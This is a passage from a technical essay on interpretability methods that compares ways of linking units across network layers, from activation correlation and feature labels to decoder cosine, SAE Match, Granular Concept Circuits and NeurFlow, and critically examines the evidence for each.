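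$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x (a_i(x) - \bar a_i)(a_j(x) - \bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (a_i(x) - \bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (a_j(x) - \bar a_j)^2}}.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_j$ are the two units' average activations. The correlation is 1 if one unit's activation is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant, and it averages 0 for unrelated units. If the wheel and car detectors were each either on or off, and the dataset had 50,000 images, their correlation would be 0.63.

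Correlation barely detects inhibition between sparse features. If two features each fire at a constant strength on one token in a thousand and never fire together, their correlation is only about −0.001. An upstream feature that always suppresses a downstream one would therefore look unrelated to it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find features with the same meaning, but a circuit graph built from correlations alone will miss inhibitory links.

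All of these scores also need a lot of data. Balcells and colleagues counted how often pairs of features in adjacent layers fired on the same token. Between layers 4 and 5, 86 per cent of pairs did so ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens, and at least 96 per cent did in 2 million tokens. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million hardly changed the correlations, with a mean absolute difference of 0.00019, but most pairs have correlations near zero and this average is a poor guide to the rare features.

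A bigger sample of the same kind of text does not help if it lacks what a feature responds to. In some SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, up to 29 per cent of features are "dead", meaning no text in the reference dataset activates them. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried to activate a sample of these features with constructed prompts. They succeeded for 62 per cent of the residual stream features and 9.1 per cent of the features on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one word or word fragment. A similarity score computed on the original dataset would have been undefined for all of these features.

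### From units to labels

A label is a short description of a unit, such as "dog" or "words related to legal disputes". Labels let a researcher compare two units without storing their activations, and they are usually what a person reads in a circuit graph.

Network Dissection, an early method for image models, starts from photographs in which people have marked where many different concepts appear. It finds the regions where a unit is highly active and labels the unit with the concept whose marked regions overlap them best. CLIP-Dissect avoids manual annotation by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to estimate how well each candidate concept fits each image. For language models, the usual procedure is to show another language model the texts that most activate a unit and ask what they have in common.

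*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 earlier evaluation methods into one framework. Each method compares the unit's activations with a list of which inputs contain the concept. Several of these label scores are therefore the same as the activation scores above, with the concept in place of the downstream unit. Sufficiency becomes recall, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. Necessity becomes precision, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Jaccard similarity becomes intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection uses.

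They illustrate the difference with six animal pictures and a neuron that fires only for the three that show pets:

| Proposed label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall does not distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", and precision is equally high for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing half of a correct concept's labels or adding extra ones. Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Perhaps the most common check, showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the label fits, measures only recall.

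When units are linked by comparing their labels, any bias in the labels also biases the comparison. A method that tends to produce broad labels may label both a pet detector and a fish detector "animal", so they appear to match. Two pet detectors may appear not to match if the method tends to produce narrow labels and labels one "dog" and the other "cat".

Once each unit has a label, the labels can be compared automatically. One option is to convert both labels into vectors with a text-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and take the cosine between them. Another is to ask a language model to judge how well the labels match. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate pairs of labels as different, possibly the same, or the same. Their instructions gave "words related to data labeling and classification"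 and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format" as an example of a full match. That is a generous standard, and a stricter example might have produced fewer matches from the same labels.

### How accurate the labels are

Neither comparison checks the labels against the activations, so any mistakes in the labels affect both. Balcells and colleagues' results show how serious this can be. They used labels written by GPT-3.5 and taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with the texts that activate them. The table gives shortened versions of some of the labels, with the correlation between the two features' activations.

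| Correlation | Upstream label | Downstream label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | Names followed by a country or position | The word "aur" |
| 0.992 | A specific place, possibly a country or region | The term "ria" |
| 0.991 | Padding or cushioning | Objects with flat surfaces |
| 0.757 | Technical terms and jargon | Musical instruments and genres |
| 0.709 | The surname "Mul" | The city of Varanasi |
| 0.208 | Technology-related terms | Digital technologies, tools and platforms |

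The team checked the activating texts for the first three pairs and found that the upstream labels were wrong. The upstream features detect "aur", "ria" and the words "pad" and "pads". A judge with access only to the labels would probably reject all three pairs. The next two pairs come from a random sample that the team published without correcting the labels, so the features may partly differ in meaning. The last pair has the opposite problem. Its labels are nearly synonymous and would rank first among the six pairs by similarity, but its activations are only weakly correlated.

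Some of the labels that look mismatched are related. Another pair, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.622, links expressions of approval or disapproval to mentions of thumbs, which makes sense for a phrase such as "thumbs up". Label errors may also have affected the correlation cut-off at which the study counts a feature as passing unchanged to the next layer. An experimenter set the cut-off at about 0.95 by judging whether pairs of labels seemed equivalent, so it may be too strict if inaccurate labels made equivalent features look different.

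*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia's default labels now come from GPT-4o mini, and that the site also has some from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes like "aur", but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still find many errors.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe features and used a judge to compare their descriptions with existing automatic labels. Only about 27 per cent of the cases that the judge scored as zero were mistakes by the fine-tuned model. The rest came from poor automatic labels (43.5 per cent), sparse activations that made prediction difficult (18 per cent) and errors by the judge (11 per cent). These figures cover only the failures, so they do not give a general error rate for labels, but they suggest that when two descriptions of a feature disagree, the reference label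 is more likely to be wrong than the new description. The judge's errors often came from small differences in wording, which would equally affect a judge that compared labels across layers.

A more basic difficulty is that no SAE feature comes with a correct description to check labels against. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that different language models often write contradictory labels for the same feature. They treat agreement between several models as a sign of reliability, but acknowledge that the models may share biases. They also separate faults in the labels from faults in the features. A label may omit a shared context or a shared word fragment, as happened with "ria". A feature may have no coherent pattern to describe, or two features may split a concept arbitrarily, for example by each firing on its own subset of mathematical terms. If the SAEs for two adjacent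 layers split mathematics differently, an upstream and a downstream feature could have the same accurate label but rarely fire together.

Researchers usually estimate a label's quality by giving it to another language model and testing whether that model can predict the feature's activations. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a serious flaw in one common version of this test. The model is given short passages with some tokens (words or word fragments) marked, and must decide whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the examples stored on Neuronpedia, the strongest activation nearly always falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

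Chen reconstructed the marks because Neuronpedia had not saved them, and the size of the gap depends on that reconstruction. If the marks in the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would not be statistically clear. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut. But a score of 0.838 means less when a rule that ignores the label can match or beat it.

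Chen then built a fairer test from passages cut at random positions. Predictions based on the correct labels had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the true activations of 49 features, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. The labels therefore contain information about when features fire. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about a tenth of the variance, though some of the shortfall may be due to errors by the predicting model.

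The evidence for SAE features in image models is more limited. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an automatic pipeline outperformed human users at describing features and predicting their activations, but the direct comparison covered only two features. The paper also reports that SAEs could reconstruct the image model's activations very accurately while their features remained hard to interpret.

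### Directions in activation space

Geometric comparison needs neither labels nor data. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the decoder directions of two SAE features, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 if the features write in the same direction, 0 if their directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For random directions in $n$ dimensions, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2's smallest model. The best match among 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. Real features tend to cluster, so the chance level in practice is probably higher.

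Laptev and colleagues match each feature to its nearest neighbour, the feature in another SAE with the highest cosine similarity. They usually start from a feature in the residual stream and look for its source in the previous layer's residual stream, the attention heads' output, or the output of the layer of neurons. A high similarity only with a feature in the earlier residual stream suggests that the feature was carried over, while a high similarity only with one in the neurons' output suggests that the neurons created it. One feature related to particle physics had a similarity of 0.82 with a feature for datasets and measurements in the neurons' output, but 0.3 with its closest match in the previous residual stream, a feature for dark matter. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the neurons added measurement to the existing physics theme.

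Nearest-neighbour matching can match several features to the same one. It also finds a match, however poor, for every feature, so the researcher has to decide when a match is too weak to count. Laptev and colleagues use different cut-offs for different layers.

SAE Match, the method that Balagansky and colleagues introduced, requires one-to-one pairs instead. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ of the later layer's features that makes matched decoder directions as close as possible overall:

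$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert d_i - d_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 .$$

Every feature appears in exactly one pair, so the lengths of the directions contribute the same total under every permutation. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the dot products $d_i \cdot d_{\pi(i)}$. This is a standard assignment problem, which existing algorithms can solve.

One-to-one matching can prevent a feature from being paired with its closest counterpart. If upstream features $u_1$ and $u_2$ have cosines of 0.9 and 0.85 with downstream feature $v_1$, and 0.8 and 0.2 with $v_2$, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with $v_1$. One-to-one matching maximises the total cosine, so it pairs $u_1$ with $v_2$ and $u_2$ with $v_1$, for a total of 1.65, rather than $u_1$ with $v_1$ and $u_2$ with $v_2$, for a total of 1.1. Feature $u_1$ loses its best partner because $u_2$ has no good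 alternative. The rule also finds a partner for features that have no real counterpart, which may be common. At the 0.95 cut-off, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the features in GPT-2 small had no counterpart in an adjacent layer.

SAE Match also adjusts for scale. The SAEs it matches keep a feature at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$, and these thresholds rise in later layers as activations grow. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divide the encoder weights by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives features with higher thresholds longer decoder directions. With this adjustment, their judge rated more of the matched pairs as similar. Laptev and colleagues later found that the adjustment barely changed which features were matched in most versions of the method. They also found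 that nearest-neighbour matching approximated the next layer's activations better than one-to-one matching did.

In Gemma 2, the judge rated almost none of SAE Match's early-layer pairs as the same, and the share rose only after about the tenth layer. Poor matching could explain this, since the early SAEs vary considerably in how many features are active at once, and choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the approximation of the next layer's activations. But matched features in early layers sometimes fired together, so some pairs may have been better than their labels suggested. Balagansky and colleagues think these features may be polysemantic, which would make any short label inadequate.

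A geometric score is valid only if a direction means the same thing in both layers. The shared residual stream makes this plausible in a transformer, but there is no reason to expect it without skip connections. Suppose that two layers have activation spaces of the same size and that only linear maps surround the second layer. We could rotate the second space and apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it. The network would compute the same function, but every cosine between the two layers could change. A nonlinearity such as ReLU rules out most rotations, but we could still reorder the units without changing the function. Cosine similarity between directions in different layers is therefore meaningless in a network without skip connections, such as InceptionV1.

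The spaces may also have different sizes. The published SAEs for Gemma 2's attention heads work on 2,048-dimensional activations from before the heads' output enters the residual stream, so Laptev and colleagues could not use them and trained new ones. Even within the residual stream, alignment is a matter of degree. Balcells and colleagues worry that the stream's internal organisation may change gradually over many layers, and that decoder cosine ignores the data passing through the model. They dropped decoder cosine after unpromising early results. Laptev and colleagues, working on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, found that decoder cosine was a good guide to which features fire together.

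### What a unit reads and what it writes

All the labels discussed so far describe the inputs that activate a unit. A label can also describe the unit's effect on what comes after it, and the two labels can differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model becomes more likely to write about war. Someone who saw only the activating sentences would probably label the feature "business competition" rather than "war", the label its effect alone would suggest. Together, the two labels suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

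Two methods can be used to describe a feature's output. The first, which needs less compute, multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next words, and lists the words with the highest scores. The second amplifies the feature while the model processes random text and lists the words whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a description based on the list.

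The input test uses a language model to write sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not, then checks which set activates it more on average. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating inputs passed 85.6 per cent of the time, and those based on the decoder direction passed 71.2 per cent. The output test amplifies the feature and generates text. A judge then tries to pick that text out of three sets, two of which were produced by amplifying other features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, the input-based descriptions passed 49.2 per cent of the time and the decoder-based ones 56.5 per cent. Each kind of description thus did better on the test it was designed for. *FADE* (2025), which uses four measures of label quality, including one that tests the feature's causal role, similarly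 concludes that descriptions judged on a single measure are often incomplete or misleading.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example, and for another 23 per cent, the output description was a more general version of the input one. For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation.

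These findings suggest a problem with how researchers usually use similarity to assess links. Comparing two units' input-based labels or activating inputs compares what each unit reads, and decoder cosine compares what each unit writes. But a signal passes along a link from what the upstream unit writes to what the downstream unit reads, so comparing those two should give better evidence for the link. This is an inference from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, which concern single features rather than links.

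The "war" feature could be linked to a downstream unit that fires on financial reports or to one that fires on descriptions of conflict. Comparing input labels favours the first, because the feature's input label, "business competition", is closer to "financial reports" than to "conflict". Comparing the feature's output description with the downstream units' input descriptions favours the second, which seems more likely to use what the feature contributes. The choice of comparison should matter less for a carried-over unit, because the upstream and downstream units respond to and produce much the same thing.

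The proposal has two weaknesses. First, existing output descriptions cover a unit's effect on the model's final choice of words, but linking units requires a description of its effect on the next layer. These effects may differ most in early layers, where descriptions based on the decoder direction did worse on the output test. Second, comparing what one unit writes with what another reads doesn't test only whether they represent the same thing. The numerical version of this comparison, the product of decoder and encoder directions, is already used to estimate functional dependence. If it were also used to measure alignment, the two criteria would provide less independent evidence than one would expect from their names.

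## Granular Concept Circuits: requiring both criteria for every link

Granular Concept Circuits (GCC), which Kwon and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, accepts a link only if it passes tests of both functional dependence and semantic alignment. Given one query image, the method searches an image classifier for several circuits, each meant to represent one concept in the image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the team found 17 circuits in the classifier ResNet50 and described three as representing sky, flags and a clock. Rajaram and colleagues' gradient-based method instead builds a single circuit from a few example images.

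### The two scores

The Neuron Sensitivity Score starts from the zero-ablation score $D_{ij}(x, 0)$, the drop in each unit $j$ of the next layer when the experimenter sets upstream unit $i$ to zero on the query $x$. GCC counts any rise as zero, which excludes inhibitory links, and then divides each drop by the sum of the drops across the next layer:

$$S^{\text{NS}}_{ij}(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, D_{ij}(x,0))}{\sum_m \max(0,\, D_{im}(x,0))}.$$

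Suppose ablating an upstream unit causes drops of 3.0, 0.5 and −0.2 in three downstream units, where the negative value means the third unit rises. The positive drops sum to 3.5. Dividing each positive drop by this sum gives the first two units scores of 0.857 and 0.143, and the third unit scores 0.

Drops a thousand times smaller (0.003, 0.0005 and −0.0002) would give the same scores. The division removes the size of the effect and keeps only how the upstream unit's positive influence is split among the downstream units. An upstream unit that has almost no effect can therefore have a link with a score of 0.857.

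The score also doesn't measure how strongly the downstream unit depends on the upstream one, although Kwon and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of strong dependence. If the first downstream unit in the example had an activation of 100 and the second had one of 0.5, the first would lose 3 per cent of its activation and the second all of it. The first would still score six times as high.

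The score covers every route between the two places where the team records activations. In ResNets, these places are the ends of successive residual blocks, each containing several layers. In transformers, the team records the hidden neurons in each block's feed-forward network, so an effect may also pass through the next block's attention layer. The team ablates only one upstream unit at a time, because testing every combination of $N$ units would take $2^N$ runs.

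The Semantic Flow Score is the same as the activation overlap $O_{ij}$ from the previous section. It is the share of the upstream unit's top $k$ images that are also among the downstream unit's top $k$. Unlike sensitivity, this score doesn't depend on the query. Two units get the same score for a photograph of a scoreboard as for one of a peacock, even if they are polysemantic and the scoreboard activates them for a reason that their top images don't show.

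The name "flow" is also misleading. Both units have $k$ top images, so swapping the upstream and downstream units would leave the score unchanged, and two unconnected units could score 1. Yet KAIST (2025), the university where the team works, describes the score as an indicator of "how strongly that feature is transmitted to the next concept". In GCC, only the sensitivity score has a direction or provides any evidence of transmission.

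### Growing a circuit from a root unit

GCC begins by choosing root units. A unit qualifies if its activation on the query ranks in the top 1 per cent of its activations across the dataset. A limit of 10 per cent would produce more circuits and a wider variety of concepts, but Kwon and colleagues warn that some of these circuits might be less relevant to the query.

From each root unit, the algorithm computes the sensitivity of every unit in the next layer and keeps the highest scores. It sets the cut-off with peaks-over-threshold, a technique from the statistics of extreme events. The analyst picks a high percentile $u$ and models how far the scores $S$ above it exceed it, usually with a generalised Pareto distribution:

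$$P(S - u > y \mid S > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess, and $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail thins out. The technique needs no assumption about the rest of the distribution, and the team chose it to avoid tuning a threshold by hand. The analyst still has to choose the percentile, and the team recommends a value between 90 and 95. In a layer with 2,048 channels, about 102 lie above the 95th percentile.

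Since a percentile is relative, it does not restore the information about size that the division removed. Some scores will lie above the 95th percentile even when the upstream unit has a negligible effect. The top 1 per cent rule offers some protection for root units, which are at least unusually active on the query, but it does not apply to the units that GCC adds later.

The remaining candidates must have at least the average semantic flow for their layer. The team chose the average because a stricter cut-off could remove valid links between polysemantic units. How strict the average is depends on how many units share any images. Suppose that $k$ is 50 and the next layer has 2,048 channels, of which 100 share ten top images each with the upstream unit and the rest share none. The average channel then shares about half an image, so a channel that shared one would pass, although one shared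 image is weak evidence of a common meaning among so many candidates.

Units that pass both tests join the circuit, and each becomes a new starting point. The search continues forward through the network until no more units pass, and the team then repeats it for the next root unit. Because GCC does not start from a class, it can find a concept that several classes share. One circuit in ResNet50 responded to a radiating pattern in both daisies and peacocks, and another responded to wheels in tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

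The paper gives two versions of the alignment test. Its prose compares each candidate with the root unit, while its pseudocode compares each candidate with the previous unit in the chain. The two versions are the same for the first link but can differ after that. Under the pseudocode, the first and third units could share no top images even if each shares half of its top images with the second.

This affects how we interpret the circuits that Kwon and colleagues present as the gradual refinement of a concept. In ResNet50, a circuit for a peacock runs from broad blue tones to blue scales and textured surfaces, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. In a vision transformer, a circuit for a cauliflower starts with a ball, a flower and a hot-air balloon and reaches a turtle shell and cherry tomatoes. The network may be building a more specific concept at each step, but a chain in which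 each unit only has to resemble its neighbour could drift in much the same way.

### The reason for the second score

Kwon and colleagues added the alignment test to remove spurious links. They expect sensitivity alone to admit such links because the network is nonlinear. On their project page, they illustrate the problem with a root unit and two candidates that both have high sensitivity. They keep the candidate that shares a recognisable concept, "Fluffy Hair", with the root, and discard the other because its semantic flow is low.

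Their objection that such a link is hard to interpret is reasonable, since a circuit diagram is for people to read.

Nonlinearity does not support their other objection, that the link may misrepresent how the units relate. If zeroing the upstream unit lowers the downstream unit's activation on the query image, the downstream unit depended on it for that image, whatever their top images show. The measurement could still mislead, for example if the upstream unit is rarely zero. Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value might reveal this, but comparing top images would not. The alignment test can therefore make a circuit easier to read without making its links more accurate, and it may remove real links. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong connections may remain hard to interpret even after filtering, and that strict thresholds may split one concept across several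 pathways.

### What happens when the circuits are removed

The main experiment tests whether the network needs the units in its circuits. For 100 random ImageNet images, the team zeroed the units in the circuits and measured the change in the logit, the raw class score from which a classifier computes its probabilities. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of units outside the circuits and the same number chosen at random. The table gives the drops, calculated from the reported logits.

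| | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 | 18.23 |
| Drop: circuit units | 10.76 | 11.28 | 8.01 | 4.39 | 8.61 |
| Drop: units outside | 1.05 | 2.88 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| Drop: random units | 1.51 | 3.66 | 1.91 | 2.33 | 2.35 |

Some of the paper's averages don't match its own results. It gives 1.74 for units outside the circuits, but its logits imply 1.60. Its text also reports an average drop of 8.67 for the ResNets, but the two ResNets average 11.02. These errors don't change the ranking of the three conditions.

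The paper's text also labels the drops as percentage points, which makes them easy to misunderstand. If one class's logit falls by 8.61 while another's stays the same, the odds of the first class against the second fall by a factor of about 5,500, but if both logits fall by 8.61, the odds don't change. We therefore can't work out from the table how many images the networks would misclassify.

For transformers, the team measured accuracy instead, because layer normalisation can hide differences in logits. Removing the circuits lowered the average accuracy of three models from 73.57 to 39.72 per cent, while removing random units lowered it only to 72.76 per cent. Without the circuits, accuracy fell by 45 percentage points for the Swin transformer, 38.4 for the image model from CLIP, and 18.1 for the standard vision transformer, ViT. Removing random units raised ViT's accuracy from 76.61 to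 77.19 per cent.

These large differences are good evidence that GCC finds units that matter for the query, but much weaker evidence for the links between them. GCC picks root units because they are unusually active on the query, and zeroing a very active unit will usually disturb the network more than zeroing a less active one. Randomly chosen units are mostly less active, so the random baseline doesn't control for this. A fairer baseline would remove equally active units that GCC had not linked together.

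Another result suggests that the root units may account for much of the effect. Kwon and colleagues lowered the percentile for the sensitivity cut-off in ResNet50 from 95 to 60. This admits more units to the circuits, so they expected larger logit drops, but the drops stayed much the same. Three of the logits they report after ablation lie between 6.41 and 6.92, and another is 10.42. (The average drop they give, 5.66, is smaller than the drop implied by any of these logits.) They suggest that only a small part of the network responds to a given query and the rest is redundant. But the root units are the same at every percentile, so we would expect similar drops if removing them caused most of the drop.

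Kwon and colleagues describe the circuits as faithful, meaning that a circuit can perform the task by itself. Testing this requires keeping the circuit and disabling everything else, because removing a circuit can only show that it is necessary. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) run such a test on vision transformers in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They keep the original signal on the circuit's links and replace the signal on all other links with values from a version of the image in which the main object has been painted out. They call a circuit faithful only if the network then performs almost as well as before. GCC's closest equivalent removes only as many units outside the circuit as the circuit contains, and leaves the rest of the network working.

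The team's poster draws too strong a conclusion when it takes the small drop from removing outside units as evidence that the circuits capture almost all of the necessary signal. If two outside units can substitute for each other, both might be important even though removing either one alone would have little effect.

### Testing the links and asking people

Kwon and colleagues tested links in one experiment, on the last block of ResNet50. Performance fell as they removed links in descending order of sensitivity and rose as they inserted links in the same order. The curves were slightly steeper for Rajaram and colleagues' gradient-based method, so its highest-ranked links mattered a little more. Kwon and colleagues reply that their method has a different aim, since it separates individual concepts, while the other method produces one circuit tied to a class.

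That is a fair defence of the method, but we learn little from the experiment about requiring both criteria. The order of removal depends on sensitivity alone, and alignment affects only which links are available to remove. The ranking is also hard to interpret when it includes links from different upstream units. A link with a score of 0.8 from a unit that barely affects the next layer would come before a link with a score of 0.3 from a unit with a very large effect.

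Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. On a scale of one to five, the circuits averaged 3.65 for relevance to the query, 4.0 for the diversity of their concepts and 4.45 for how well they represented several queries at once. The team thinks relevance scored lowest because GCC also picks up backgrounds and other secondary details. More than 90 per cent of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70 per cent said that GCC captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than Visual Concept Connectome, an earlier method that represents a concept as a direction in a layer rather than as a set of units.

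Participants' approval of the connections is less informative than it seems, because GCC had already used top-activating images to choose the links. The diagrams represent each unit with four of its ten top-activating images, cropped to the region where the unit is most active, so two linked units are likely to have similar pictures. Participants who compare those pictures are partly checking whether GCC's filter worked, and they can't tell from the pictures whether one unit affects the other.

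A more revealing example is a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 classified as a soccer ball. The team either zeroed the units of circuits from the last residual block or doubled their activations. Zeroing a circuit whose pictures resembled soccer balls greatly increased the logit for the correct class. Among the doubled circuits, one with schipperke-related pictures increased that logit the most. In both cases, the pictures help explain the circuit's effect on the output, which supports the idea that the circuits have the meanings the team gives them. However, this is only one image, and it tests whole circuits rather than links.

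### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments shows whether requiring both criteria works better than requiring one. To find out, the team would have to run GCC once without the alignment test and once without the sensitivity test, then compare the resulting circuits with the originals. The paper, its supplement and the poster report no such comparison.

The version without the alignment test would be especially useful. If removing the same number of units from its circuits lowered the logits as much as it does with the full method, the alignment score would serve to make diagrams easier to read. A smaller drop would support Kwon and colleagues' claim that the discarded links are spurious, while a larger drop would mean that the alignment test discards units the network relies on.

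The version without the sensitivity test would show how much of the result comes from similarity alone. Removing the units it selects could well cause a large drop too, since units that share top images with a root unit are also likely to be active on the query. In that case, the main experiment would provide little support for the sensitivity test. All versions should start from the same root units, and the team should also report the effect of removing only the root units.

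### Repeated channel numbers

Another problem is that all six ResNet50 circuits in Kwon and colleagues' two sets of examples repeat the root unit's channel number in the next block. Channel 861 appears in four successive blocks of the network's third stage, and channel 450 appears in the last two blocks of that stage. Channels 618, 1374, 1617 and 1804 each appear in all three blocks of the fourth stage. If channel numbers had no significance, a root unit with three links into a layer of 2,048 channels would have about a 0.15 per cent chance of linking to the channel with its own number.

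The likely explanation is the skip connection, which adds each input channel to the output channel with the same number. Within a stage, the output of channel $c$ is

$$y_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_c + F_c(x)),$$

where $F_c(x)$ is what the block itself contributes. Suppose that channel 861 has an input of 6 and the block adds 0.5. If zeroing the input doesn't change the block's contribution, the output falls from 6.5 to 0.5, a drop of 6. If two other channels fall by 0.5 and 0.3 because of changes within the block, channel 861 gets a sensitivity score of 0.88 and the others get 0.07 and 0.04. The input and output of channel 861 would also share many top images, because most of the output is simply the input.

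The channel numbers suggest that many of the displayed links connect a unit to its carried-over copy, though Kwon and colleagues do not discuss this. If so, requiring both criteria favours copies, since a copy depends heavily on the original and responds to the same images.

Channel 450 provides a small check on this explanation. Its number stops recurring at the boundary between the third and fourth stages, where the circuit continues with channels 95, 267 and 1556. The number of channels doubles at such a boundary, so the skip path has to pass through its own convolution, an arrangement that *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) describes in a smaller network of the same family. Channel 450 in one stage then has no special relation to channel 450 in the next, so the repetition should end there, as it does.

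A unit with a repeated number is not necessarily a copy. Longon measured how strongly each output channel responds to two artificial images, one optimised to excite the skip path's contribution and the other to excite the block's. In ResNet18, some channels passed the input feature through almost unchanged, some replaced it with the block's feature, and others mixed the two. In the final block, every channel replaced the input feature almost completely. Four of the six repeated channels in the GCC examples continue into the final block of ResNet50. If ResNet50 behaves the same way, at least the last links of those four may not be copies. The alignment test makes complete replacement by an unrelated feature less likely, but its cut-off is too lenient to rule it out.

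Even a link that partly copies its input may involve some computation. *Visualizing Residual Networks* (Chu, Yang and Tadinada, 2017) concluded from visualisations that skip connections lead layers to refine existing features. Longon found channels that seem to combine a small version of a pattern from the skip path with a larger one from the block, so that the output responds to both sizes, though he cautions that his criteria probably produce false positives. If such a channel appeared in a GCC circuit, the link to it would describe a real step towards recognising an object at different distances, and an analyst who dismissed every repeated number as a copy would miss it.

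An experimenter could distinguish these cases by removing the channel's value from the skip path while leaving the block's own input intact. For a copy, this would eliminate nearly all of the downstream activation. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) records the channel's input, the block's contribution before the addition, and the output after it, which are the quantities this experiment requires.

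Units carried over by skip connections cannot explain all of GCC's results. VGG19 has no skip connections, yet removing its circuits lowered the logit by 8.01, compared with 1.91 for random units. The transformer circuits use hidden neurons in the feed-forward networks, and no skip connection joins a hidden neuron to the same-numbered neuron in the next block. In both cases, GCC must find important units in some other way, perhaps largely by starting from highly active root units.

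## Linking by dependence first and grouping by meaning afterwards

Kwon and colleagues use similarity to decide whether a link exists. An analyst can instead choose links by dependence alone, then use similarity to group and name the linked units. A wheel detector that also fires for bicycles would keep its link to a car detector, and its response to bicycles would affect only its group and name. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for image classifiers, and people who read attribution graphs of language models do something similar by hand.

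### Dependence as a change in top patches

NeurFlow builds a separate graph for each class, such as "bee". It starts from the output unit for that class and works backwards, adding the units from each layer that most affect those already in the graph.

It defines a unit's concept as the $k$ image patches that activate it most strongly, with $k$ usually set to 50. These are chosen from about 2,500 patches, made by cropping images that the network assigns to the class to 100, 50 and 25 per cent of their original dimensions. Because the images depend on the class, a unit can have a different concept in each graph. In the graph for a class of car, the concept of an InceptionV1 dog detector that also carries the car signal would have to consist of patches from car images, even if dogs dominate the detector's top images in the full dataset.

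Let $V_j$ be the downstream unit's top patches, and $V_j^{-S}$ its top patches after an experimenter removes a set $S$ of upstream units. NeurFlow's loss is the share of the original patches that stay in the top $k$:

$$L(S, j) = \frac{|V_j^{-S} \cap V_j|}{k}.$$

The core upstream units are the set of at most $\tau$ units, usually 16, whose removal gives the lowest loss. Suppose that removing 16 units leaves 10 of a car detector's 50 top patches in the top 50, for a loss of 10/50 = 0.2. If the removal had put all 2,500 patches in a random order, one of the original 50 would remain there on average, for a loss of 0.02.

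This measures dependence as a change in meaning rather than in activation. If removing the units halved the car detector's activation on every patch, the patches would keep their order and the loss would be 1, as if the units had no effect. Conversely, if hundreds of patches had almost equal activations, a tiny disturbance could replace most of the top 50.

A new set of patches may not represent a new meaning. Neighbouring patches overlap by half, so one patch showing a car's front wheel could replace another showing the same wheel. Someone would have to look at the 40 new patches to find out whether the detector in the example now responds to something else.

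A layer with 2,048 channels has about $4 \times 10^{39}$ possible sets of 16, so Cao and colleagues approximate the search with integrated gradients. They score each upstream unit on the downstream unit's top patches and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores. These can include inhibitory units, which GCC excludes, but only if they are active on those patches. The approximation can therefore miss a unit that shapes a concept by stopping the downstream unit from firing on other inputs. For example, an upstream unit that stops the car detector from firing on trees in the background may be inactive on all 50 top patches and score zero, although removing it would bring trees into the top 50.

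### From core units to groups

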